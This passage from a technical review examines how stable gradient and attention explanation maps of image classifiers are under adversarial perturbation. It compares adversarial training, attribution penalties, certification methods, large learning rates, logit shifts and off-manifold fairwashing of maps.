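The same study showed Gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student rated maps from all three kinds of network for 20 pictures from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without knowing which network produced each map. The students rated from 1 to 5 whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and the averages were 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with the filter. For trust in the classification, the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. When asked to choose the most comprehensible of three maps side by side, 58% chose the one from the filtered network, 27% the adversarially trained one and 15% the ordinary one.

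Adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement in the ratings, and the filter adds very little to trust. The students described the ordinary maps as noisy and those from adversarially trained models as sharper but incomplete. They never compared maps of a picture before and after a perturbation, so their ratings reflect how the maps look and can't be used to judge fragility.

### Penalising the attribution directly

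Adversarial training controls the total change in the loss, not how that change is divided among the pixels. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, built a training objective around this difference. For a picture $x$ and a perturbed version $x'$, they compute Integrated Gradients of the loss along the path from $x$ to $x'$. The original picture takes the place of the usual blank baseline. The entries of the result add up to $\ell(x')-\ell(x)$, and the objective is

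$$\ell(x)+\lambda\max_{x'}\ s\big(\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\big),$$

where $s$ measures the size of the attribution.

If $s$ adds up the entries and $\lambda=1$, the objective becomes $\ell(x)+\max_{x'}(\ell(x')-\ell(x))$, which is exactly adversarial training. The weakness is that entries can cancel. If one pixel contributes +3 to the change in the loss and another −3, the sum is zero, and adversarial training has no reason to prevent it. Adding up absolute values gives 6 instead. That choice of $s$ is IG-NORM, the method that Wang and colleagues later used as a rival to their own. A second version, IG-SUM-NORM, adds the absolute values to the adversarial loss:

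$$\max_{x'}\big\{\ell(x')+\beta\,\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\|_1\big\}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of the extra term. *FAR* (2020) generalises the scheme to other attribution maps and measures of difference, and adversarial training is again a special case.

The penalised quantity equals the change in the map that a user would see only if the path from the user's baseline to the perturbed picture passes through the original picture. Ordinary Integrated Gradients instead takes a straight line from the baseline to the perturbed picture. For a small budget $\epsilon$ per pixel, the IG-NORM penalty is approximately $\epsilon\|\nabla\ell\|_1$, so it penalises the size of the gradient. Even a linear loss, whose gradient is the same everywhere, incurs this penalty. Part of the benefit may therefore come from smaller gradients, as with the gradient penalties in the previous section.

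Chen and colleagues tested the networks with the attack that Ghorbani and colleagues designed to displace the most important pixels. The first four columns of results show the percentage of the top 100 pixels in the Integrated Gradients map that stayed in the top 100 after the attack. For Flower, a set of flower photographs, the columns use the top 1,000 pixels instead. GTSRB is a set of traffic sign images.

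| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | GTSRB | Flower | Accuracy, Flower | Accuracy under attack, Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.6 | 39.0 | 54.2 | 8.1 | 86.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 62.6 | 46.1 | 68.9 | 55.9 | 83.8% | 41.9% |
| IG-NORM | 71.4 | 59.2 | 74.8 | 64.7 | 85.3% | 24.3% |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 72.5 | 72.1 | 74.0 | 66.3 | 82.4% | 47.1% |

These attacks deliberately target the map, and adversarial training alone makes the maps more stable against them on every dataset. It achieves about four fifths of the best improvement on Flower but only about a fifth on Fashion-MNIST, so the penalty on the attribution clearly helps there. The penalty's advantage is less consistent when measured by rank correlation. IG-SUM-NORM beats adversarial training on all four datasets, but IG-NORM does slightly worse than it on Fashion-MNIST and Flower.

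The objective is hard to optimise because it requires second derivatives. When training stopped on MNIST, the ordinary loss was about 1 and the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. Training also became very unstable as networks got deeper, which fits the poor accuracy of IG-NORM in the later ResNet-20 comparison by Wang and colleagues. Mehrpanah and colleagues say the main limitation of such explicit penalties is that they scale poorly.

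### Certifying the largest possible change

All the results above depend on a search, and a better search might do more damage. A certificate removes that doubt by proving a limit that holds for every perturbation within a budget. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, obtain one with interval arithmetic:

1. Replace each pixel value with an interval, such as the original value plus or minus 0.025.
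2. Pass the intervals forward through the network, computing the lowest and highest value that each unit could take.
3. Use them to find the lowest and highest possible slope of each activation.
4. Pass these slope intervals backward through the weights. The result is a lower and an upper limit for every entry of the input gradient.

Every map that an attacker could produce within the budget lies inside the resulting box. If even the point in the box closest to the target map is too far from it, no targeted attack within the budget can succeed. The calculation takes about as much computation as four forward passes. The same method can cover small changes to the weights.

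The limits are valid but can be very loose, because interval arithmetic ignores how units depend on each other. The function $\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its gradient is 1 on both sides of zero. For inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, each unit could be on or off. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, even though one is on exactly when the other is off, so it allows any gradient from 0 to 2. A failed certificate may therefore be due more to the method than to the network. On pneumonia X-rays, for example, an ordinarily trained network resisted attacks well but still could not be certified.

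Wicker and colleagues therefore add the total width of the gradient intervals to the training loss. A width of zero would mean the gradient is constant throughout the budget, so the penalty pushes the network towards being linear around each picture. Training for certified predictions also narrows the intervals, but Wicker and colleagues report that training on the gradient intervals narrows them by about another factor of 100.

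The method lowers accuracy. On MNIST, test accuracy fell by about 2% for every 0.01 added to the training budget. On small medical images, it fell by 3% for pneumonia X-rays, 5% for skin conditions and 20% for blood cells. For blood cells, the share of images with a certified map rose from 0% to 73%. The method does not handle pooling or batch normalisation, and its limits become too loose to be useful on networks as large as VGG-16. The convolutional network in these tests had only two convolutional layers and took 28×28 images.

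Some of the certificates are also weak. For untargeted attacks on MNIST, Wicker and colleagues compare the length of the furthest map in the box with the length of the original, and count a ratio below 2 as robust. A map with every sign reversed has a ratio of 1, so it would pass.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify maps for full-size ImageNet classifiers without retraining them. They mark the top $K$% of pixels in a map as important and the rest as unimportant, then repeat this for many copies of the picture with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If a pixel gets the same mark in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the copies, its mark cannot change under any perturbation shorter than

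$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Other pixels get no certificate. Sampling can only estimate the fraction, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

The method needs only the finished maps, so it works for any attribution method and any architecture. It shows which pixels are certified as stable, whereas earlier certificates gave one similarity score for the whole picture. Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks and found that LRP and RISE best balanced certified stability, localisation and faithfulness. RISE hides random parts of the picture and records how the output changes.

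The guarantee applies to the marks after smoothing over noisy copies, not to the map of the original picture. The certified distance can also be short compared with the attacks described so far. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $\tau=0.75$, $R$ is 0.17 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, while changing every value in a 224×224 colour picture by 1/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.5. The interval method covered changes of 0.025 to every value at once, more than six times 1/255, but only for very small networks.

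A certificate of "stability" may cover the prediction rather than the map. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) calls an explanation stable if the prediction rarely changes when a few more features are added to those the explanation selected. A network could meet this condition and still produce a completely different map for a nearly identical image.

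## Learning rate and flat minima

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly moving its weights $\theta$ a short way against the gradient of the training loss $L$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each training step. Penalties and adversarial searches make every step slower, but changing the learning rate does not. In 2026 Mehrpanah and colleagues argued that a large learning rate can stabilize Gradient maps by itself, because it keeps the weights out of sharply curved regions of the loss, and in a flat region the network's output can't change too steeply with its input.

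### The edge of stability

Parameter sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss $L$ with respect to the weights. For a single weight with loss $\tfrac12a\theta^2$, the sharpness is $a$, and each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta a$. With $a=20$, a learning rate of 0.09 gives a factor of −0.8, so the weight converges to the minimum at zero. A rate of 0.11 gives −1.2, so each step overshoots zero and lands further away. Gradient descent can therefore settle at a minimum only if the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$.

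Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from the whole training set. The sharpness usually rose to the limit of $2/\eta$, then stayed at or just above it. This limit is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01 and 20 for a rate of 0.1. On a quadratic loss, training beyond the limit would diverge, but the networks' loss kept falling over longer periods, even though it went up and down from step to step.

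The learning rate keeps the sharpness down. When Cohen and colleagues cut the rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped only near the new limit. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 with a close approximation to infinitely small steps, which effectively removes the limit, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,228. A schedule that lowers the learning rate late in training may therefore undo some of the flattening.

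Standard momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, raises the limit on sharpness to $(2+2\mu)/\eta$, where $\mu$ is the momentum parameter. With $\mu=0.9$ and a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 380. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness typically drops at the end of training because the loss has small second derivatives when predictions are confident. Low sharpness and a small input Hessian can therefore partly reflect confident predictions.

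### Training on small batches

Most networks train with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Cohen and colleagues found that with SGD, the sharpness doesn't always settle at a fixed value, let alone a predictable one. Larger learning rates and smaller batches both lower the sharpness.

Under SGD, batch sharpness reaches $2/\eta$, while the sharpness of the full loss stays lower. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, define batch sharpness as the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives a formula for the gap between the two and uses it to explain why the gap depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size.

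The step from weights to inputs needs a limit on the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, not only the largest. Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved one for square loss and one example per step, at a minimum where the network fits every example exactly. Let $a_i$ be the gradient of the output for example $i$ with respect to the weights. At such a minimum, the Hessian is $G$, the average of $a_ia_i^\top$, and its trace is the average of $\|a_i\|^2$. The limit is

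$$\operatorname{tr}G\le\frac2\eta .$$

One way to derive it is as follows.

1. Near the minimum, a step on example $i$ multiplies the weights' deviation from the minimum by $I-\eta a_ia_i^\top$.
2. The mean squared deviation can stay bounded from every starting point only if the average trace of $(I-\eta a_ia_i^\top)^2$ is no larger than the number of weights, $p$.
3. That trace equals $p-2\eta\|a_i\|^2+\eta^2\|a_i\|^4$, so the average of $\|a_i\|^4$ is at most $2/\eta$ times the average of $\|a_i\|^2$.
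4. The average of $\|a_i\|^4$ is at least the square of the average of $\|a_i\|^2$. Dividing by the latter gives the limit.

Full-batch training restricts only the largest eigenvalue, so it allows a much larger trace. Batches of $b$ examples fall in between. For them, the same derivation gives a looser limit of $2b/\eta$, so the $2/\eta$ limit doesn't automatically apply to ordinary SGD.

### From the weights to the input

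Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, connect the two spaces through the first layer. That layer multiplies the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_1$. Let $e$ be the derivative of the output $f$ with respect to the product $W_1x$, which is the error vector that backpropagation passes back to the first layer. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_{W_1}f=e\,x^\top,\qquad \nabla_xf=W_1^\top e .$$

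The weight gradient has length $\|e\|\,\|x\|$, and the input gradient has length at most $\|W_1\|_2\,\|e\|$. Eliminating $\|e\|$ gives

$$\|\nabla_xf\|\le\frac{\|W_1\|_2}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1}f\| .$$

For example, if the input has length 5, the first layer has spectral norm 2 and the weight gradient has length 2.5, the slope is at most 1. Averaging the squares over the $n$ training examples brings in the trace from before:

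$$\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_xf(x_i)\|^2\le\frac{\|W_1\|_2^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\,\operatorname{tr}G .$$

If the trace is at most $2/\eta$ and the first layer's norm stays the same, multiplying the learning rate by 100 divides the upper limit on the root-mean-square slope by 10.

But the first layer's norm can change. In a ReLU network, multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the second layer's weights by 10 changes the sharpness but not the outputs or input gradients. Ma and Ying reply that SGD tends to keep the layers balanced. In a fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, the first layer's norm rose from 1.03 to 2.27 over 50,000 steps and had almost levelled off by the end. Because the bound contains the square of this norm, the increase still loosens the bound nearly fivefold.

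Shared weights are a bigger problem. Ma and Ying include convolutional networks in their argument, but these networks use the same first-layer weights at many positions, and the positions' contributions to the derivative with respect to a shared weight can cancel. Suppose one weight $w$ multiplies each of two pixels and the next layer subtracts the results, so that $f=wx_1-wx_2$. At $x=(1,1)$ the derivative with respect to $w$ is zero, so the first-layer bound would imply that the input gradient is zero, but it is actually $(w,-w)$. Vision transformers also share first-layer weights, across image patches.

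The connection may still hold in practice. Ma and Ying trained a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST and a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with various learning rates and batch sizes. In both cases, solutions with smaller weight gradients also had smaller input gradients. Large learning rates and small batches tended to make both gradients smaller.

The same reasoning works at any layer that doesn't share weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues use a version that adds up all the layers, which they credit to Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, and Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*. Let $h_{l-1}$ be the vector that enters layer $l$ and $\theta_l$ the layer's weight matrix. The weight gradient of layer $l$ is that layer's error vector times $h_{l-1}^\top$, and the route back to the input passes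 through $\theta_l$ and the derivative of $h_{l-1}$. Adding the squared bounds gives

$$c(x)\,\|\nabla_xf\|^2\le\|\nabla_\theta f\|^2,\qquad c(x)=\sum_l\frac{\|h_{l-1}\|^2}{\|\theta_l\|^2\,\|\nabla_xh_{l-1}\|^2}.$$

For $l=1$, the incoming vector is $x$ itself, so we recover the first-layer bound. A large $c(x)$ means that the layers receive strong signals that change slowly with the input.

### From slope to curvature

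Everything so far limits the slope. For the square loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, where $y$ is now the target value, the input Hessian is

$$\nabla_xf\,\nabla_xf^\top+(f-y)\,\nabla_x^2f .$$

At a perfect fit, the second term vanishes. The first term's only non-zero eigenvalue is the squared slope, so limiting the slope also limits the loss's curvature. But the corresponding eigenvector is the gradient, so this term affects only the gradient's length. An explanation map of $f$ changes direction because of $\nabla_x^2f$, which appears only in the second term.

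For the log-probabilities of a classifier with many classes, the corresponding first term is the softmax term, which can change the map's direction. Mehrpanah and colleagues neglect the rest of the Hessian because the predicted class has a probability near 1. That isn't a sufficient reason, because at a probability of $1-\epsilon$ both parts shrink roughly in proportion to $\epsilon$, so neither becomes negligible relative to the other. In a ReLU network, the neglected part is zero inside each linear region, but the jumps between regions remain.

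Their Proposition 1 compares two networks trained by SGD with constant learning rates $\eta_1<\eta_2$. It states that the network with the larger rate has, on average, an input Hessian whose largest eigenvalue is no greater, up to approximation. It makes three assumptions:

- Training is close to convergence, where a linear approximation of its dynamics is stable.
- The loss is twice continuously differentiable in both weights and inputs.
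- The coefficient $c(x)$ does not fall as the learning rate rises.

Mehrpanah and colleagues tested the third assumption directly, but only on a three-layer network trained on MNIST. Across 500 validation images, $c(x)$ rose with the learning rate, most clearly late in training. On the same kind of network, larger rates made the maps steadier well before convergence, so the effect may not depend on the first assumption. They argue that the second assumption holds in practice for log-probabilities, but it fails at the kinks of the ReLU networks in their main experiments.

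Even with all three assumptions, the proof has a gap. It writes the expected curvature as

$$\frac1{c}\left(\frac2\eta-s\right),$$

where $s$ is the combined slack in the two bounds, and it relies on $s$ shrinking as the learning rate rises. A shrinking slack can reverse the conclusion. Learning rates of 0.005 and 0.5 give limits of 400 and 4. If $c=1$ and the slacks are 399 and 1, the curvatures are 1 and 3, so the larger rate gives the more curved network. Large slack at the small rate is quite possible, because Mehrpanah and colleagues deliberately chose their baseline rates below the edge of stability. The proposition gives a reason to run the experiment, but it doesn't settle the result in advance.

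### Seven ways of training on Imagenette

The main experiment compares seven training regimes on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. One of them, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), is explicitly designed to find flat regions of the loss. At each step it moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This is adversarial training with the perturbation applied to the weights instead of the image, and it needs a second forward and backward pass at each step.

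Sensitivity in the table is the average distance between original and attacked maps, measured as before. The value after ± is the spread across 500 images, and the angles are the averages converted to angles. The smooth activation is softplus for ResNet-50 and GELU for the transformer.

| Training | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | Sensitivity, ResNet-50 | Angle | Accuracy, ViT-B/16 | Sensitivity, ViT-B/16 | Angle |
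|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, small learning rate | 77% | 0.61 ± 0.54 | 35° | 67% | 0.11 | 6° |
| Smooth activation during training | 75% | 0.10 ± 0.21 | 6° | 63% | 0.07 | 4° |
| Smooth activation swapped in afterwards | 10% | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0° | 59% | 0.06 | 3° |
| Penalty on gradient length | 84% | 0.11 ± 0.31 | 6° | 74% | 0.08 | 5° |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 ± 0.29 | 12° | 68% | 0.08 | 5° |
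| SAM | 79% | 0.30 ± 0.54 | 17° | 66% | 0.10 | 6° |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 ± 0.24 | 6° | 73% | 0.07 | 4° |

On ResNet-50, the large learning rate reduces the average turn from about 35 degrees to about 6 and raises accuracy by six points. The transformer's maps were already fairly steady, so they had less room to improve. Every spread for the transformer is below 0.1.

A spread of 0.24 around an average of 0.10 means that the maps for a few images must have changed much more than the rest. For example, if 95% of the maps moved by 0.05 and 5% by 1.1, the average and spread would nearly match the reported values. Each map in that 5% would have turned by 67 degrees.

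A single large learning rate made the transformer's training unstable. The weight gradient of the final classifier is an error vector times the features that enter it, so it grows with the norm of those features, which tends to be large in vision transformers. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore used a rate of 0.1 for the body of the network and 0.01 for the classifier, compared with 0.001 throughout in the baseline. In the same paper, the benefit of larger rates generally did not extend to maps made from standard attention weights.

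### How far to trust the comparison

For ResNet-50, Mehrpanah and colleagues also measured how far random perturbations move the maps. The average was 0.23 for the baseline and 0.15 for the large learning rate. The 0.15 is odd because it is higher than the 0.10 from the worst-case search, and a true worst case can't move the maps less than a random perturbation of the same size.

Either the random perturbations were larger or the search failed to find the most damaging ones. The search took only ten steps, and the paper doesn't give a separate size for the random perturbations. The same discrepancy is clearer in the network with swapped activations, which scored 0.00 under the search and 0.13 under random perturbation. Its 0.00 is not evidence of useful stability, because random perturbation had a larger effect and because the network classifies at chance level.

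The fall from 0.61 to 0.10 may therefore overstate the protection against a determined attacker. The large learning rate still does better than the baseline on the random test, but the improvement is much smaller, from about 13 degrees to 9. SAM and the large learning rate both score 0.15 on that test. On the transformer, random perturbation gives 0.05 for the baseline and 0.01 for the large rate, both below the search results, as expected.

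The choice of baseline also affects the size of the gain. ResNet-50's baseline rate was 0.005 and its large rate was 0.5. Mehrpanah and colleagues kept the baseline low because several rival methods diverged at higher rates, and they tuned each rival's own setting at that rate. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the learning rate, but it doesn't show how the methods compare when each has its best learning rate. ResNets commonly start training at around 0.1, so many people may already be getting part of the benefit.

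Adversarial training was also at a disadvantage on ResNet-50 because its perturbation budget was 0.0001 on standardised pixel values, far less than one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. The result is therefore weak evidence of how adversarial training performs at the strengths people normally use.

Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training each network when its training loss reached a common threshold, so a closer fit to the training images doesn't explain the gain. The network with the large learning rate was more accurate on the validation images, which they also used to measure the maps, but better generalisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The softplus network matched the large-rate network on both stability tests with an accuracy of only 75%, and in a wider comparison of learning rates, sensitivity sometimes fell without any change in accuracy. Because training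 stopped at a threshold, the networks may not have reached the near-converged state that Proposition 1 assumes.

Much of the large learning rate's effect may come from shorter input gradients. Gradients became shorter as the learning rate rose, as the link between weights and inputs would suggest, and penalising gradient length directly gave nearly the same results on ResNet-50 as the large learning rate. No regime in the comparison penalises the input Hessian, so the comparison can't show whether a large learning rate is as good as a true curvature penalty.

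Mehrpanah and colleagues rank the large learning rate first overall, partly because it adds no computation and no setting to tune. The gradient-length penalty is slightly ahead if we add up only the ranks for accuracy and sensitivity on the two networks, with a total of 7 against 8 (lower is better). Training with the penalty is much slower, so the large learning rate is the more practical choice for many users.

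The results on smaller images are less uniform. The table gives the average sensitivity of Gradient maps for smaller networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, a set of 96×96 photographs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ViT-Tiny | STL-10, ResNet-34 | STL-10, ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Penalty on gradient length | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| SAM | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
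| Large learning rate | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.65 |

The large learning rate improves on the baseline in every column, though barely for the transformer on STL-10, which has few training images. SAM and the gradient penalty make the ResNet-18 maps less stable than the baseline maps. The gain also depends on the attribution method. On the same ResNet-18, the large learning rate raises the sensitivity of Integrated Gradients from 0.11 to 0.14.

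A larger learning rate isn't always better. On ResNet-50, average sensitivity rose again at excessively large values, and beyond some point training diverges. Mehrpanah and colleagues also warn that their theory may not apply to adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size separately for each weight. These include Adam and its variants, the usual choice for training transformers.

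## Failures that low curvature does not remove

Explanations can still fail in four ways when input curvature is low. The first involves attention maps. On Imagenette, the large learning rate that made a vision transformer's Gradient maps more stable made several of its attention maps less stable. An explanation can also fail because it reflects an arbitrary part of a logit, because someone has changed how the model behaves on inputs unlike real data, or because the map is stable but wrong.

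### Attention maps

A vision transformer computes a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$ for each image patch. To decide how much patch $i$ should draw on patch $j$, it takes the score $q_i^\top k_j$ and applies softmax. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the attention weights are

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i^\top k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q_i^\top k_m}} .$$

The weights for patch $i$ add up to 1. Their entropy, $-\sum_j a_{ij}\ln a_{ij}$, measures how evenly they are spread. It is zero when one patch gets all the weight and reaches its maximum when all patches get equal weight, which for 196 patches is $\ln 196$, or about 5.28.

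In 2026 Mehrpanah and colleagues proved that a lower limit on entropy restricts how far an attention map can move. If no input can push the entropy below some minimum, every map that an attacker can produce has at least that much entropy. Raising the minimum shrinks the set of such maps, so the largest distance between two of them can't grow. If the minimum equals the maximum possible entropy, only the uniform map is left and no attack can change it.

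Larger weights in the network loosen this restriction. Suppose each picture has two patches whose scores differ by $su$, where $u$ varies between −1 and 1 from picture to picture and $s$ depends on the network's weights. With $s=0.1$, the first patch's attention weight stays between 0.475 and 0.525. With $s=10$, it can range from almost 0 to almost 1.

Larger learning rates have a similar effect in real transformers. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that the spectral norm $\sigma$ of the combined key and query matrices rises with the learning rate. They cite an earlier bound in which the lowest attainable attention entropy is of order $T\sigma e^{-\sigma\sigma_x}$, where $T$ is the number of patches and $\sigma_x$ depends on the layer's input. In their ViT-B/16, the average entropy fell from 5.3 in every layer at a learning rate of 0.001 to between 4.0 and 4.9 at 0.45. An entropy of 4.0 corresponds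 to spreading attention evenly over about 55 patches.

The theorem sets an upper limit on how far an attack could move a map, but the actual movement may be smaller. A layer that puts all its weight on the same patch for every picture has zero entropy and a map that never changes.

To test whether normalisation causes the problem, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced softmax with unnormalised kernel attention. Its weights are $\phi(q_i)^\top\phi(k_j)$, where $\phi$ acts on each entry separately. These weights need not add up to 1, so the entropy argument no longer applies.

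The table gives the average sensitivity of five kinds of attention map under attack, first at the small learning rate and then at the large one. Rollout and flow trace attention back through the layers. The Imagenette networks are ViT-B/16, and the CIFAR-10 networks are ViT-Tiny.

| Map | Softmax, Imagenette | Kernel, Imagenette | Softmax, CIFAR-10 | Kernel, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.14 → 0.14 | 0.47 → 0.33 | 0.91 → 0.00 | 0.52 → 0.25 |
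| Average over layers | 0.03 → 0.11 | 0.09 → 0.09 | 0.59 → 0.34 | 0.29 → 0.18 |
| Rollout | 0.12 → 0.35 | 0.29 → 0.17 | 0.70 → 0.77 | 0.85 → 0.74 |
| Flow | 0.19 → 0.40 | 0.17 → 0.15 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.36 → 0.26 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.73 → 1.01 | 1.01 → 0.85 | 1.14 → 1.22 |

The Imagenette results mostly fit the entropy account. The large learning rate roughly doubles or triples the sensitivity of three kinds of map with softmax, while it makes three kinds more stable with kernel attention. But kernel attention is less stable than softmax at the small rate. Even at the large rate, only its flow map is more stable than the corresponding softmax map at the small rate. Mehrpanah and colleagues present kernel attention as a test of the mechanism, not a finished remedy.

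The CIFAR-10 results fit less well, because the large rate also made three of the five softmax maps more stable. The published entropies don't help explain this. For the softmax networks, they are all within 0.0001 of the maximum, which is hard to reconcile with sensitivities near 1. The likely cause is an extra softmax that Mehrpanah and colleagues applied before computing entropy, so that unnormalised weights would add up to 1. If they applied it to the softmax networks too, even a map with all its weight on one of the 64 patches would have an entropy of 4.14, against a maximum of 4.16.

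On STL-10, which has few training images, the large rate made four of the five kernel maps less stable. The gains on the other datasets appeared only when $\phi$ was GELU. Mehrpanah and colleagues leave to future work why Softplus, which has a similar shape, did not produce them.

Someone who needs a stable map of a transformer can use its gradients instead of its attention, since the gradients were already fairly steady on Imagenette. Adversarial training also helped a little with softmax attention, reducing the sensitivity of the final-layer map from 0.14 to 0.10, but that network's attention was almost uniform, with an average entropy of 5.27. Raising the softmax temperature, which divides all the scores by a constant, has the same drawback because it steadies the map by making the patches look equally important.

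### The predictions do not determine the logits

Adding the same function $c(x)$ to every logit does not change the probabilities, but it adds $\nabla c$ to every logit gradient and the Hessian of $c$ to every logit Hessian.

Take a classifier with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and logits $z_1=x$ and $z_2=-x$. The probability of class 1 is $1/(1+e^{-2x})$, so $y$ does not affect the prediction. The table shows the effect of adding a function of $y$ to both logits.

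| Function added to both logits | None | 3y | 10y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of z₁ at the origin | (1, 0) | (1, 3) | (1, 0) |
| Gradient of z₁ after a step of 0.1 along y | (1, 0) | (1, 3) | (1, 2) |
| Hessian norm of z₁ | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Probability of class 1 at the origin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient of log p₁ at the origin | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

With $3y$ added, the logit map gives $y$ three times as much relevance as $x$. The logit has no curvature, so the map is the same at every input and a stability test would not detect a problem. With $10y^2$ added, a step of 0.1 rotates the logit gradient by 63 degrees, although the classifier's predictions are unchanged. A penalty on the logit's Hessian could remove this curvature during training without changing any predictions.

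Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude from this shift argument that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless, and they recommend against using logit gradients to interpret a classifier. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem with an altered convolutional network. The alteration strongly distorted the maps computed from logits but did not change the probabilities or the maps computed from them.

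Yet ordinary logit maps often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a logit can also model what pictures in its class look like. If we read $e^{z_i(x)}$ as an unnormalised probability density for pictures of class $i$, the logit gradient shows which pixel changes would make the picture more typical of the class. The resulting map may show a recognisable outline of a dog without showing how the network tells dogs from cats.

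The simplest solution is to differentiate the log-probability, as in the last row of the table. Srinivas and colleagues used gradients of the loss for this reason in their work on low-curvature networks. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) shows that gradients taken before and after softmax can give completely different estimates of how much an activation contributes to a class.

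A model's predictions do not fully determine its log-probability gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, fast oscillation $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss, which changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but can change a derivative by $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the derivative can change by up to 10.

Low curvature does help here, because this oscillation has second derivatives as large as $\epsilon m^2=100{,}000$. Suppose that the losses of two networks differ by at most $\epsilon$ near a picture and that both have Hessian norms of at most $K$ there. Let $s$ be the length of the difference between their gradients, and move a distance $h$ each way along that difference. The gap between the losses can change by at most $2\epsilon$ over this stretch, and curvature can account for at most $2Kh^2$ of the discrepancy from a straight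 line. Therefore

$$2hs\le 2\epsilon+2Kh^2,\qquad\text{and with } h=\sqrt{\epsilon/K},\qquad s\le2\sqrt{\epsilon K}.$$

For $K=10$, the gradients differ by at most 0.2 if the two losses agree to within $\epsilon=0.001$ everywhere within 0.01 of the picture. This region includes perturbed pictures that would never occur in a test set.

### Models that agree only on real data

A network's training and testing normally cover only the data manifold. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proved that this leaves most of a gradient map undetermined.

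Suppose that the data manifold has $d$ dimensions in a space of $n$ inputs. Near any picture, we can choose coordinates so that the first $d$ run along the manifold and the others are zero on it. Let $f$ be the network's output on the manifold, and choose a derivative $v_i$ for each of the other directions. The function

$$F=f(x_1,\dots,x_d)+\sum_{i=d+1}^{n}v_i(x_1,\dots,x_d)\,x_i$$

equals $f$ on the manifold, because every term in the sum is zero there. Its derivative in direction $i$ is $v_i$. The proof then joins these local functions smoothly, using weights that add up to 1. The derivatives along the manifold stay as they were, while those perpendicular to it are free.

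A second model can therefore have the same outputs on all real data but a map close to almost any chosen target. When the entries are rescaled to be no larger than 0.5, the mean squared error between the map and its target is at most $d/n$. For 3,072 inputs and a 30-dimensional data manifold, this limit would be about 0.01. That guarantee is weak for sparse targets, because a blank map would have an error of only 0.0024 against a target with 30 entries of 0.5 and zeros everywhere else.

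The experiments are more persuasive. Anders and colleagues altered networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 so that their explanation maps showed the number 42. SSIM between the maps and the target was around 0.8, while accuracy changed by about 0.2% and the mean squared difference in class probabilities was on the order of 0.001. The altered maps also appeared on test images, and a single altered network could affect Gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients at once.

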